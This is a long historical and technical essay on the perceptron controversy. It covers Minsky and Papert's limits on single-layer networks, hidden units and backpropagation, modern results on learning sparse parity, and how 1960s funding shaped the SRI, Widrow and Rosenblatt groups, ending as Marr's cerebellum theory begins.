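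Minsky and Papert were cautious about the practical value of these results. For convexity on a 100 by 100 retina, the midpoint test takes about 12.5 million units. The thresholds are sharp, so a little noise can spoil the answer, and a slight change in the definition of a pattern can make it impossible for a low-order perceptron to recognise. They wrote in 1967 that low-order recognition often has the character of a "trick". For instance, a diameter-limited perceptron can recognise triangles by counting corners and rejecting any picture with a loose line end, but the method does not work for squares. Context also makes recognition harder. Deciding whether a picture consists of one horizontal line across the retina has order 2, but deciding whether it contains such a line among other things has no bounded order. This is a precise case of the trouble with crowded scenes that Rosenblatt described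 in 1962.

### The comparison with serial computers

Minsky and Papert also showed that connectedness is not hard for every kind of machine, so the theorem does count against perceptrons. They wrote a program that tests connectedness one step at a time. It scans the squares in a fixed order until it finds a black square straight after a white one, which must lie on an edge of the figure. It marks that square and follows the edge round. If it meets a square that comes earlier in the order than the marked one, it has already visited this piece, so it returns to the mark and resumes the scan. If it gets back to the mark without meeting an earlier square, the piece is new. The first black square starts the first piece, so any new piece after that means the figure is disconnected, and the program stops. If the scan reaches the last square, the figure is connected.

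The program has to remember only two positions, one for the scan and one for the tour. On a 100 by 100 retina that takes 28 bits, 14 for each position. The program examines no square more than three times, so it never needs more than 30,000 looks. A serial program for parity needs even less memory, only its current position and one bit that it flips at each black point. These demands are tiny compared with units that cover many hundreds of points, or weights in the hundreds of thousands, and Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is a serial problem by nature.

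The comparison involves time as well as memory. A perceptron gives its answer in two stages, however large the retina, while the program has to examine the picture in successive steps. But a parallel machine has to compute all its units for every picture, though only a few may bear on the answer. Minsky and Papert wanted to know how much extra computation the saving in time requires. They established one case in which this trade-off is very unfavourable, for one kind of parallel machine.

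The bounds in the 1969 book apply to machines with limited association units and one layer of weights. Rosenblatt had shown that a large enough network without loops can compute any predicate. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky said that a machine needs internal loops to count the objects in a picture, which the 1969 theorems do not prove.

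## Whether the limits held for networks with several trained layers

Readers who took *Perceptrons* as the end of neural networks went well beyond its theorems. Their conclusion needs three statements together:

- A perceptron whose association units each cover a limited part of the retina cannot compute parity or connectedness on large retinas.
- A machine that cannot compute these predicates is not worth studying, either as a model of the brain or as a route to artificial intelligence.
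- Networks with several trained layers have the same limits, or else nobody will find a way to train them.

Minsky and Papert proved the statement about limited association units. Whether parity and connectedness are fair tests depends on what the machine is for, and a colleague of Rosenblatt's disputed their fairness within a year. The statement about several trained layers does not distinguish between representing a predicate and learning it. A network can represent a predicate if some setting of its weights gives the right answer for every picture, and can learn it if a training rule finds such a setting in a reasonable time. For a single-layer network, the convergence theorem guarantees that the error-correction rule eventually learns any predicate the network can represent. In 1969 nobody had a comparable theorem for networks with more trained layers.

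### What a hidden unit adds

Researchers later called units between the inputs and the output "hidden units". One hidden unit is enough to compute exclusive-or. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) introduces the subject with an example in which each of the two inputs connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

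| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit plays the same role as the association unit that covers both points in the 1969 theory, but it is an ordinary threshold unit, so a training rule could set its incoming weights.

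All of this was known before 1969. Olazaran recounts that J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer in a 1961 review of self-organising systems, published in the same journal volume as Minsky's survey of artificial intelligence. Hawkins also noted that the share of functions a single threshold unit can compute becomes "vanishingly small" as the number of inputs grows. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, and about one in 45,000 functions of five inputs. Hawkins thought networks with several layers were the most attractive remedy because they can compute any function, but reported that nobody had found general criteria for training the intermediate layers.

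Hidden units also reduce the number of units and the size of the weights needed to compute parity. For a retina of 20 points, a parity machine built from masks needs over a million units and enormous weights, but 20 hidden threshold units with weights of 1 and −1 are enough. Every hidden unit receives all 20 points with a weight of 1. Their thresholds run from 1 to 20, so n black points switch on exactly the first n hidden units. The hidden units connect to the output unit with weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1, so the weights from the units that are on add up to 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even.

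This does not contradict the parity theorem, because each hidden unit covers the whole retina. With more layers, no unit has to. For sixteen points, a network can compute the exclusive-or of eight pairs, then of the four pairs of answers, and so on until one answer remains. That takes 15 small networks like the one in the table, or 30 units, and no unit has more than three incoming connections. Restricting each unit to a few inputs therefore rules out parity only if the machine must reach its answer in a single weighted vote.

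Minsky and Papert used the name Gamba perceptron, after the Italian physicist Augusto Gamba, for a machine whose association units are themselves threshold units and may look at every point. In a 1971 progress report for MIT's Project MAC, they wrote that almost nothing was known about such a machine, but that they believed it "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". As a general statement, this was wrong, because the 20-unit parity network is a Gamba perceptron and no predicate has a higher order than parity.

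### The missing rule and the word "sterile"

The weights in the exclusive-or network were chosen by hand. A machine that has to find its own weights has no correct answer from the teacher for the hidden unit, a difficulty Rosenblatt encountered in 1962. Threshold units make this worse because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and only occasionally flips it from 0 to 1, so the error usually doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

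Several groups worked on training networks with more than one trained layer in the 1960s. Rosenblatt tried his partly random error marks. In *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (1963), a report from Rosenblatt's group, Harry Kesten studied the convergence of such a machine when its input pictures form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the chance of each picture depends only on the one before. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford also tried and failed to find a general training rule.

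*Perceptrons* addresses the question in a short passage near the end. Minsky and Papert listed what made the perceptron attractive: its linearity, its learning theorem, and its simplicity as a kind of parallel computation. They saw no reason to think these virtues would carry over to machines with many layers, but they called it "an important research problem" to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why none could be found.

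In the passage, Minsky and Papert present their view as a guess and invite others to test it. Olazaran reads the invitation as insurance against future discoveries. That may be so, but the wording is still much weaker than the conclusion many readers drew. Minsky later made it sound stronger, telling Olazaran that the book "does say" he and Papert saw no efficient way to make multilayer networks learn, and that in the 1960s "efficient" meant a few thousand trials. The printed passage contains no figure and no such claim about speed.

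Minsky and Papert's doubt did describe the obstacle correctly, though. In his 1986 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, Charles Anderson still wrote that the difficulty of learning in multilayered networks had limited their use in complex domains.

### Block's review

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt on perceptrons, reviewed Minsky and Papert's book in 1970. The blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) quotes his praise for its "mathematical virtuosity". It also quotes his objection that the title was "seriously misleading to the naive reader", because Minsky and Papert used the name for only a small part of the family of machines that Rosenblatt had described. Block compared them to a circumciser who throws the baby into the furnace, hands the father the foreskin and tells him that it will never amount to much.

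Block wrote that a perceptron enthusiast was more interested in machines with several layers, with feedback, and with connections among the units of a layer. Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple machine first, and the convergence theorem for it encouraged them because it showed that adaptive networks could, in principle, improve. Nobody thought the simple machine was a reasonable model of the brain, and no existing perceptron could "even begin to compete with a mouse". The perceptron researchers had regarded the simple machine as a "temporary handhold", and Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for the "final structure".

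Block also questioned the choice of predicates. People cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. They also cannot tell at a glance which of the two winding figures on the cover of *Perceptrons* is in one piece. Block argued that Rosenblatt, who wanted to approximate human perception, would be content to approach human abilities and would tend to count it against a machine if it exceeded them.

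Block could point only to the promise of larger machines. He conceded that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult, but thought the results suggested that rich behaviour would be found once the mathematical tools existed. He cited Rosenblatt's machines with feedback and the work of Stephen Grossberg, a young American mathematician whose networks were closer to the spirit of the perceptron than anything in the 1969 book. He concluded that the capabilities of perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored".

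Block was right that the theorems stop at one trained layer. Minsky and Papert stopped there because they believed that critical advances in many sciences had begun with a good account of the linear case. That is a good reason to study the simple machine first, but not to give up on the others. Block had shown that the question was open, but his side still had no rule for training several layers, and a list of references and an appeal for patience could hardly persuade anyone deciding what to work on or fund in 1970.

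His argument from human sight works well for parity, since failing at a task that people can do only by counting is no flaw in a brain model. The argument is less clear for connectedness. People can't judge the spirals at a glance, but they see at once that a snapped pencil is in two pieces. They can also work out the spirals by following the line with a finger, just as they can count dots, and a theory of the brain has to explain that too. Minsky and Papert considered connectedness inherently serial, which fits the way people solve the spirals.

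The argument also leaves out some tasks in the 1969 book that people find easier. People see immediately whether a page has exactly one dot on it, but no diameter-limited perceptron can do this on a large retina. People can also pick out a line that crosses a cluttered drawing, and no perceptron of bounded order can do that on retinas of every size. Rosenblatt had said in 1962 that the simple perceptron also falls short of human sight on crowded scenes.

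### Sending errors backwards

A workable rule existed within five years of the book, although hardly anyone in the field knew of it. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, had a method he called dynamic feedback, which passes information backwards through a complicated system to calculate how much each part contributes to the final error. Engineers had used similar calculations in control theory in the 1960s. Werbos wanted to apply his method to neural networks.

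Werbos told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron this way. A Harvard scientist he respected agreed that it would work but told him it was not enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead applied the method to a forecasting problem in political science, with some remarks on neural networks. Most of this comes from Werbos's memory nearly twenty years later, but Minsky also remembered the meeting, and he raised the idea unprompted when Olazaran asked him about funding. He called it "not a good discovery" because it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and could get stuck.

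The method reached the field through David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues, who presented it in 1985 as a generalisation of an earlier rule by Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff. They said that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found similar procedures. Werbos believed that his own idea had reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until after the work was published.

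Their method replaces the sudden threshold with a smooth one. If s is a unit's weighted sum minus its threshold, its output is

o = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as s grows. Any small change in a weight now changes the output slightly, and the slope of the curve, o(1 − o), measures how much the output responds. Training begins with a forward pass that computes the outputs of all the units. Then each output unit receives an error signal

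δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o)

where t is the wanted answer. A hidden unit has no t. It gets its signal from the units it acts on, each signal multiplied by the weight of the connection:

δ = o(1 − o) · (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Every weight then changes by Δw = η · δ · v, where δ is the receiving unit's δ and v is the sending unit's activity. This has the same form as the error-correction rule.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.5 when it should give 1. Its error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A hidden unit that also gives 0.5, and inhibits the output unit with a weight of −2, receives a signal of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2 × 0.125) = −0.0625. The minus sign means the hidden unit should have been less active, so the weights from its active inputs go down. In 1962 Rosenblatt had the idea of sending errors back, but because his units had abrupt thresholds, he could not calculate the signals and assigned them partly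 by chance.

If the step size is small, the procedure closely approximates gradient descent. The total error is like the height of a landscape with a direction for each weight, and each change in the weights is like a step down the steepest slope. For a single layer of linear units, the landscape is a bowl with one lowest point. With hidden units, it may have local minima, which are hollows above the lowest point where descent stops although the network still makes mistakes.

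Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the method in *Nature*, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their longer account, the book chapter *Learning Internal Representations*, appeared the same year and contains the experiments on Minsky and Papert's predicates. In one run, a network with one hidden unit solved exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four inputs. Its hidden unit came on when both inputs were off, the reverse of the hand-made network in the table. Only two of hundreds of runs failed, both in the same local minimum, where the output stayed at 0.5 for two of the four inputs. Learning was faster with more hidden units, taking an average of about 245 presentations with two and about 120 with 32.

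A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned parity after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible pictures. Its solution was the counting network described above, except that its hidden units counted the white points. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported successes on inputs of up to eight points, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines "was misplaced".

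The experiments showed that a rule could find useful hidden units without anyone specifying what those units should do, which is what Hawkins had found missing in 1961. They provided little evidence about parity, because the four-point network was trained on every possible picture thousands of times, leaving no new pictures to test it on.

### The 1988 epilogue

Minsky and Papert replied in an epilogue to an expanded edition of their book. They argued that back-propagation was only a way of calculating a gradient, and that it shared the old weakness of hill-climbing methods, which work on easy problems but usually become impractical on large ones. They wrote that "virtually nothing has been proved" about the range of problems on which the method is both efficient and dependable. It can also miss a solution that exists, and in that narrow sense it is weaker than the perceptron rule. The parity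 experiment had taken 45,200 trials for four points, and they could not tell whether this was a good result without knowing why it needed so many. Exclusive-or had taken 2,232 trials, and Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the machine learned it at all or that it learned so slowly.

Minsky and Papert were right that small successes prove little about large problems, but there was already some evidence from a larger one. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units, to turn English text into speech sounds. After 50,000 training cycles it was 95 per cent accurate on the 1,024 words in its training set, and 78 per cent accurate on a continuation of the text not used in training. Gradient descent has since trained networks with many billions of weights, so the general prediction that it would not scale was wrong.

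The epilogue was also wrong to claim that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness, because a network with enough layers can do it. The network first marks one black square, such as the first in reading order. Each later layer has one unit per square, which fires to mark its square if that square is black and it or one of its four neighbours is already marked. A threshold unit can do this with a weight of 5 for the square's colour, a weight of 1 for each of the five marks, and a threshold of 6. The marks spread until they fill the connected piece, and the figure is connected if no black square remains unmarked.

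Each unit in the spreading layers takes input only from a square and its neighbours, so a winding figure on a 100 by 100 retina can need more than 5,000 layers. A network that processes all pairs of squares at once needs only about 13 stages, but roughly 10¹² units in each. This is the trade-off between time and hardware that Minsky and Papert had wanted to understand in 1969. The construction shows what such a network can represent, but gives no reason to expect that training would find this solution.

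### Learning parity by gradient descent

Parity has since become a standard test of what gradient descent can learn. In the usual version, called sparse parity, only k of the n inputs matter, and the learner isn't told which. It must work out the rule from random examples, each labeled by whether an odd number of those k inputs are on. Exclusive-or is the case in which n and k are both 2.

The task is hard because the parities of any two different sets of inputs agree on exactly half of all pictures. A network that computes the parity of all but one of the chosen inputs therefore does no better than guessing, and the error landscape is almost flat around the solution. *Perceptrons* had traced the difficulty of parity to the size of the weights, but here the weights can be small and the difficulty is in finding them.

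*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that researchers expect the number of training steps to grow at least on the order of nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the secret set. This applies to fully connected networks of fixed width and depth, with starting weights that favour no direction, when each step uses fresh examples. Researchers have proved it under particular assumptions. For 100 inputs, that means at least roughly 100 steps if the secret set has two members, 10,000 if it has three and 100 million if it has five. Larger networks can often learn from fewer examples.

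Ordinary networks can represent every parity with a number of units proportional to the number of inputs, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the full set of examples cannot learn all of them in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. The result concerns the worst case, so most targets may still be easy. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step and is closer to common practice. It is also a limit on gradient descent, not on learning in general. If the answers contain no noise, a computer can find which inputs a parity depends on by solving linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, using little more than one example per input.

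When k is small, training does work, but networks trained on sparse parity often show "grokking", in which they fit their training examples long before they answer correctly on new ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a change to gradient descent that shortens this delay, and it uses networks with one hidden layer on three such problems: 2 secret inputs out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. Minsky and Papert asked in 1969 how learning compares with a blind search through the possibilities. These three problems have only 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 possible secret sets, so a computer could try them all.

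Extra units can replace extra steps. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction in which one gradient measurement identifies a secret set of k inputs, provided the network already has units prepared for every group of k − 1 inputs. With 100 inputs and 3 secret ones, this takes 14,850 hidden units. A single unit is enough if the gradient can be measured precisely enough to distinguish very small differences. Hints also help, because telling the learner the value of one of three secret inputs reduces the problem to a parity of two, which needs far fewer examples (*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*).

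The hardness proof for sparse parity does not apply directly to connectedness, which is one fixed predicate with no secret for the learner to discover. But in Minsky and Papert's figures with switches, connectedness depends on whether a count is odd or even, and a network that had fully learned connectedness would have to classify these figures correctly too. Pictures drawn at random would almost never include such a figure.

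## Three American laboratories and their money, 1963 to 1971

When *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, two of the three main American groups that had built neural network machines had already left the field. All three had spent the early 1960s on machines with one layer of adjustable weights, and none had found a general way to train a second layer. Each group's next step depended partly on this problem and partly on who would pay for the work.

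Much of the evidence comes from interviews Olazaran conducted between October and December 1989, when people were recalling events from twenty to thirty years earlier. Contracts, reports and publication dates from the time mostly match these memories, but show that some of the remembered dates are wrong.

### Minos and Shakey

Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, took up neural networks after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959. He was travelling the country to interest others in perceptrons, and he wanted engineers who could make a better adjustable weight than the motor-driven potentiometers of the Mark I. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain, who had backgrounds in physics and engineering, began this work informally, then continued it with a small grant from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Two Army contracts paid for a much larger project,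 a machine called Minos, from April 1960 to January 1966.

Minos viewed a picture through 100 lenses at once. Behind each lens, a mask filtered the image for one feature and a photocell measured the light that came through, producing 100 on-off signals. Neurophysiologists had recently found that the first stages of vision in cats and frogs pick out particular features, such as lines and moving things. The SRI group copied this idea instead of using Rosenblatt's random wiring. The 100 signals fed 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights, each made from a magnetic core with several holes. In the first version, these units formed six groups of eleven, and each group produced one output by majority vote. Training changed only the weights leading into the 66 units, so Minos was a single-layer network, like the Mark I.

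The group tried Minos on parity, aerial photographs of tanks and military map symbols. The map symbols were on 75 slides, five slightly shifted or rotated copies of each of 15 symbols. Training stopped after 75 passes through the slides because the projector broke down. Minos was still making about five errors per pass, an error rate of about 7 per cent, and the group did not test it on new slides. In their final report, Brain and his colleague J. H. Munson said that overlapping figures were particularly difficult, much as Rosenblatt had said of crowded scenes in 1962.

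Everyone in the group knew that Minos could do more if the connections after the 66 units were adjustable too. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for training both sets of connections together. Rosen told Olazaran that this problem was "most critical" and that the group never solved it. He also said that research money was running out and each small advance was getting harder.

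Meanwhile symbolic AI had begun to produce results in pattern recognition, the SRI group's subject. In 1963 Larry Roberts, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had described a program that turned pictures of simple blocks into line drawings and compared the drawings with stored facts about the shapes of objects. This impressed the SRI group. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols that John McCarthy had introduced in 1960. Minsky had also advised SRI a couple of times. Nilsson recalled that LISP "started to be more interesting than neural networks".

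Rosen recalled that the group gave up neural networks, then spent three or four months discussing what to do instead before settling on a mobile robot. The documents suggest that the two projects overlapped. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, who joined the group in 1966, dates the robot proposal to January 1965, a year before the last Minos contract ended. The sponsor's own account, DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, puts the proposal in 1964 and the first support in 1966. In the foreword to the proposal, Stanford Research Institute gave recent advances in "adaptive pattern recognition, learning systems and information processing" as the reason for starting. Hart also lists machine learning among the fields the robot was meant to bring together. So the robot began at least partly as an extension of the work on learning machines, and the break with neural networks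 was less sudden than the interviews make it sound.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US government set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, sponsored the project. Rosen recalled that selling it took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. SRI offered the robot for reconnaissance. Nilsson recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone* that someone had in mind dropping it on a road in China to count tanks.

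Shakey, named for the way it moved, was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera and a range finder. It worked in half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks. Its programs described the rooms in statements of logic, such as that a certain door was open, and used them to work out a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. This method had no equivalent of Minos's adjustable weights. The group had been working on Shakey for about three years when *Perceptrons* appeared.

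Shakey also received the kind of publicity that had embarrassed Rosenblatt in 1958. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the SRI researchers complained about the article. Olazaran thinks the article still helped them get money, but there is not much to support that, since the robot funding stopped a year or two later.

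### Widrow's change of subject

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University came to neural networks from electrical engineering. In 1959 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff found a way to train a single unit, which they called the Adaline. This was the LMS rule, for "least mean squares":

Δwᵢ = η (t − s) vᵢ

Here t is the target output, +1 or −1, and s is the unit's weighted sum, with the threshold counted as one of the weights. The unit outputs +1 when s is above zero and −1 when it is below. Rosenblatt's error-correction rule compares the target with the unit's output, so it changes the weights only when the output is wrong. The LMS rule compares the target with the sum. If the target is +1 and the sum is 0.2, the output is already correct, but the LMS rule still pushes the sum towards 1. With small steps, it brings the weights close to the setting with the smallest average squared error,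 even when no setting gives the right output for every example.

For harder tasks, Widrow's group joined several Adalines into a Madaline, which answered by majority vote. If three of five Adalines answered −1 when the answer should have been +1, changing one of the three was enough to correct the vote. The group's procedure changed the one whose weighted sum was closest to zero. William Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, found in 1962 that this usually reached a solution if the Madaline had one. The largest machine, built in the early 1960s, had 1,000 weights, each a resistor that the machine adjusted by electroplating. As in Minos, the voting rule was fixed, and training changed only the connections leading to it.

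Widrow also tried to train the connections beyond the first layer of Adalines. In 1962 he described a procedure that made the smallest possible changes to the first layer and altered the second only if no change to the first gave the right answer. He said it worked well in experiments, but the example he reported had only three Adalines feeding a fourth, and he had no proof that it would succeed in general. In 1989 he said of the larger problem, "I couldn't imagine anything to do it." He named this failure as the main reason he stopped working on neural networks.

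The other reason was that the LMS rule worked well elsewhere. An adaptive antenna has several receiving elements, multiplies the signal from each by a weight and adds the results. The LMS rule adjusts the weights to make the antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jamming transmitter. Widrow described this antenna as a single neuron without its threshold. The error of such a unit has no local minima where the rule could get stuck, and he could prove that the method would work. His group published its work on the antenna in 1967.

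Starting in 1965, R. W. Lucky and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct the distortion that each telephone line introduces. According to Widrow, this let a modem send about four times as much data without losing reliability. Bell engineers also developed filters that cancel echoes on long-distance calls. Widrow claimed credit for the LMS rule that such devices came to use, but not for either invention.

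Olazaran treats Hoff's departure for the chip maker Intel as a turning point for the group. Widrow recalled that Hoff had left in "about 1965 or 1966", but Intel did not exist until 1968. The 1967 antenna paper is better evidence of when the group changed subject, and that was still before the 1969 book. Widrow gave technical reasons for the change and did not blame a loss of funding.

Widrow later called Minsky and Papert's proofs "pretty much irrelevant" to what he had been doing. He was right about the theorems on units that receive only some of the inputs, because each Adaline in a Madaline received every input. But that did not help him train a second layer.

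### Rosenblatt's last projects

Rosenblatt stayed with perceptrons. From 1959 he ran the Cognitive Systems Research Program at Cornell University in Ithaca, which had a staff of about twenty in the early 1960s. Its largest machine was the Tobermory perceptron, built to recognise speech and named after a cat that learns to talk in a short story by Saki. George Nagy, Rosenblatt's doctoral student, gives its dimensions in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011). Sound passed through 45 filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies, and 80 detectors that registered differences. These were followed by 1,600 association units, another 1,000 association units, and 12 response units.

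Training changed only the 12,000 weights between the last association units and the response units, so Tobermory too was a single-layer network. It had nearly twice as many adjustable weights as Minos, which Olazaran calls the biggest neural network machine of the period. In March 1971 Rosenblatt wrote in the Cognitive Systems Research Program's *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40* that his group and SRI had jointly developed the magnetic cores that stored Tobermory's weights.

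In its final form, Tobermory could learn to tell apart any two syllables spoken by a variety of people, and it did reasonably well with speakers it had not heard before. Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell, remembered a grander plan in which Tobermory would see a mouse run across the room, hear it squeak, and announce aloud that it must be a mouse. The machine Rosenblatt reported on processed only sound. According to Nagy, most of the ONR money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on ordinary computers.

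Those simulations stayed close to Rosenblatt's aim of modelling the brain. One study compared how perceptrons and children who could not yet read recognised letters. In another, a perceptron received its input through a model of the cat's visual cortex. The group also simulated networks meant to separate a figure from its background, a problem the 1962 book had left open. Rosenblatt thought the most important theoretical result was a family of memory networks called "C-systems". His analysis indicated that these networks, wired statistically rather than to an exact plan, could store sequences of patterns on a scale comparable to human memory.

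Rosenblatt had also turned to experiments on animals. In the mid-1960s his programme became part of Cornell's new section of neurobiology and behaviour, and from about 1966 he studied "memory transfer" in rats. His group trained rats on a task, injected extracts of their brains into untrained rats, and tested whether these behaved as if they had learned something. If the transfer worked, some of what an animal learns would have to exist in a chemical form that survives the destruction of its neural connections, whereas a perceptron stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections. The programme's final report mentions effects on behaviour, but Rosenblatt eventually concluded that earlier reports of large effects were wrong and that any transfer was very small.

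Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his forty-third birthday. Unlike Widrow and the SRI group, he was still working on perceptrons when *Perceptrons* appeared, but by then he had little funding.

### ONR, ARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

ONR was Rosenblatt's main sponsor from 1957 to 1970. In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt also thanked an Air Force centre for its part in the Mark I and the Atomic Energy Commission for computer time at New York University. The National Science Foundation contributed later, and the National Institutes of Health contributed for one year.

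Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s his office could offer a project about 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. The first Shakey contract was on ARPA's scale, at about 300,000 dollars for about 18 months, as Nilsson recalled it. That is about 200,000 dollars a year, four or five times Denicoff's figure if his was also yearly. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives 750,000 dollars for Shakey, which may include later renewals.

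The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA provided some 75 per cent of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. A 1975 history of the agency by Richard J. Barber Associates reports that it had created a few centres of excellence in AI in the early 1960s, so its preference for symbolic AI was some years older than Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ARPA's spending on AI was said to exceed that of all other sponsors worldwide, and that MIT and Stanford received the largest share. The agency did not ask these groups to promise specific results. It chose them without formal competitive review, so Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had no open competition to enter. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned there to run Project MAC, which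 included Minsky's group.

The money also bought computers. Symbolic programmers at the ARPA centres had machines to work on, while the SRI group had no computer for simulating networks until June 1964, four years into the Minos project. ONR, however, had funded both sides, supporting Rosenblatt's work as well as Minsky's early work at MIT.

The reason Rosenblatt got nothing larger is harder to establish. Denicoff said Rosenblatt was doing "traditional science" and did not offer a large practical benefit. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. Marshall Yovits, who had managed the perceptron grants at ONR in the late 1950s and early 1960s, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Both men were explaining decisions made by their own office or its partners, and by 1989 neural networks were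 popular again, so they had some reason to present the refusals as sensible.

Yovits added that Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. ONR worked with him anyway. The lack of a clearance would have kept him out of secret projects, and it may have counted against him at ARPA, though no witness said it did.

O'Brien, by contrast, said at a memorial tribute in July 1971 that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants", and that the money had then "melted like summer snow". O'Brien was speaking eighteen years before Denicoff, and about a colleague in his own division, but a memorial speech can't be relied on for exact figures. His figure is more plausible for the early 1960s, because 50,000 dollars a year would hardly have covered a staff of about twenty and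 the building of a room-sized machine. Denicoff may have been describing ONR's usual grant, or what Rosenblatt received towards the end.

O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress attached to the defence budget for 1970. It allowed the Defense Department to support research only if the work was directly relevant to a military need. That would have been difficult to show for injecting rats with brain extract, and ONR's support for the programme did end in 1970. But money had already become harder to get. American science funding grew faster than ever before in the years after Sputnik, then from about 1965 its growth slowed markedly and sponsors began to ask for more direct returns. Rosenblatt was looking for money for bigger machines at that time.

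Symbolic AI lost money under the same rules. ARPA renewed the Shakey contract through 1971 and then, as Nilsson put it, said "no more robots". Hart attributed this to the Mansfield Amendment. Their dates are roughly right. In a February 1972 lecture, *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, Raphael (1972) still credited an ARPA contract, though it may have covered only the software. Nilsson remembered that after the robot money stopped, the group kept its planning programs going for a couple of years by having them give instructions to a person instead of the robot. The Communications of the ACM article gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted ARPA itself, which is too late for that law to have ended Shakey.

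In Kuipers and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found symbolic AI, attributes the end of Shakey to a change of taste at ARPA, which moved its AI money from robots to speech understanding and programs that use large amounts of expert knowledge. SRI went on to work in both fields.

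## Marr's and Albus's theories of the cerebellum

While American laboratories were giving up neural networks or running short of money for them, David Marr, a research student at Trinity College, Cambridge, used one to explain the cerebellum. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) proposed that the cerebellum learns motor skills, and worked out what nearly every type of cell in it would have to do. James Albus, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, independently reached a similar theory. Marr did not mention perceptrons in his paper. He had found his central idea while looking for a way the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, might store information. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, Albus (1971) started from Rosenblatt's perceptron and argued that the cerebellum is a modified version of it.

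### The wiring of the cerebellum

The cerebellum lies at the back of the head, beneath the cerebrum. People with a damaged cerebellum can still move, but their movements are clumsy and badly timed. The cerebellum attracted theorists because its outer layer, the cerebellar cortex, has nearly the same simple wiring everywhere. John Eccles, Masao Ito and János Szentágothai described that wiring in a 1967 book, and both Marr and Albus relied on their description.

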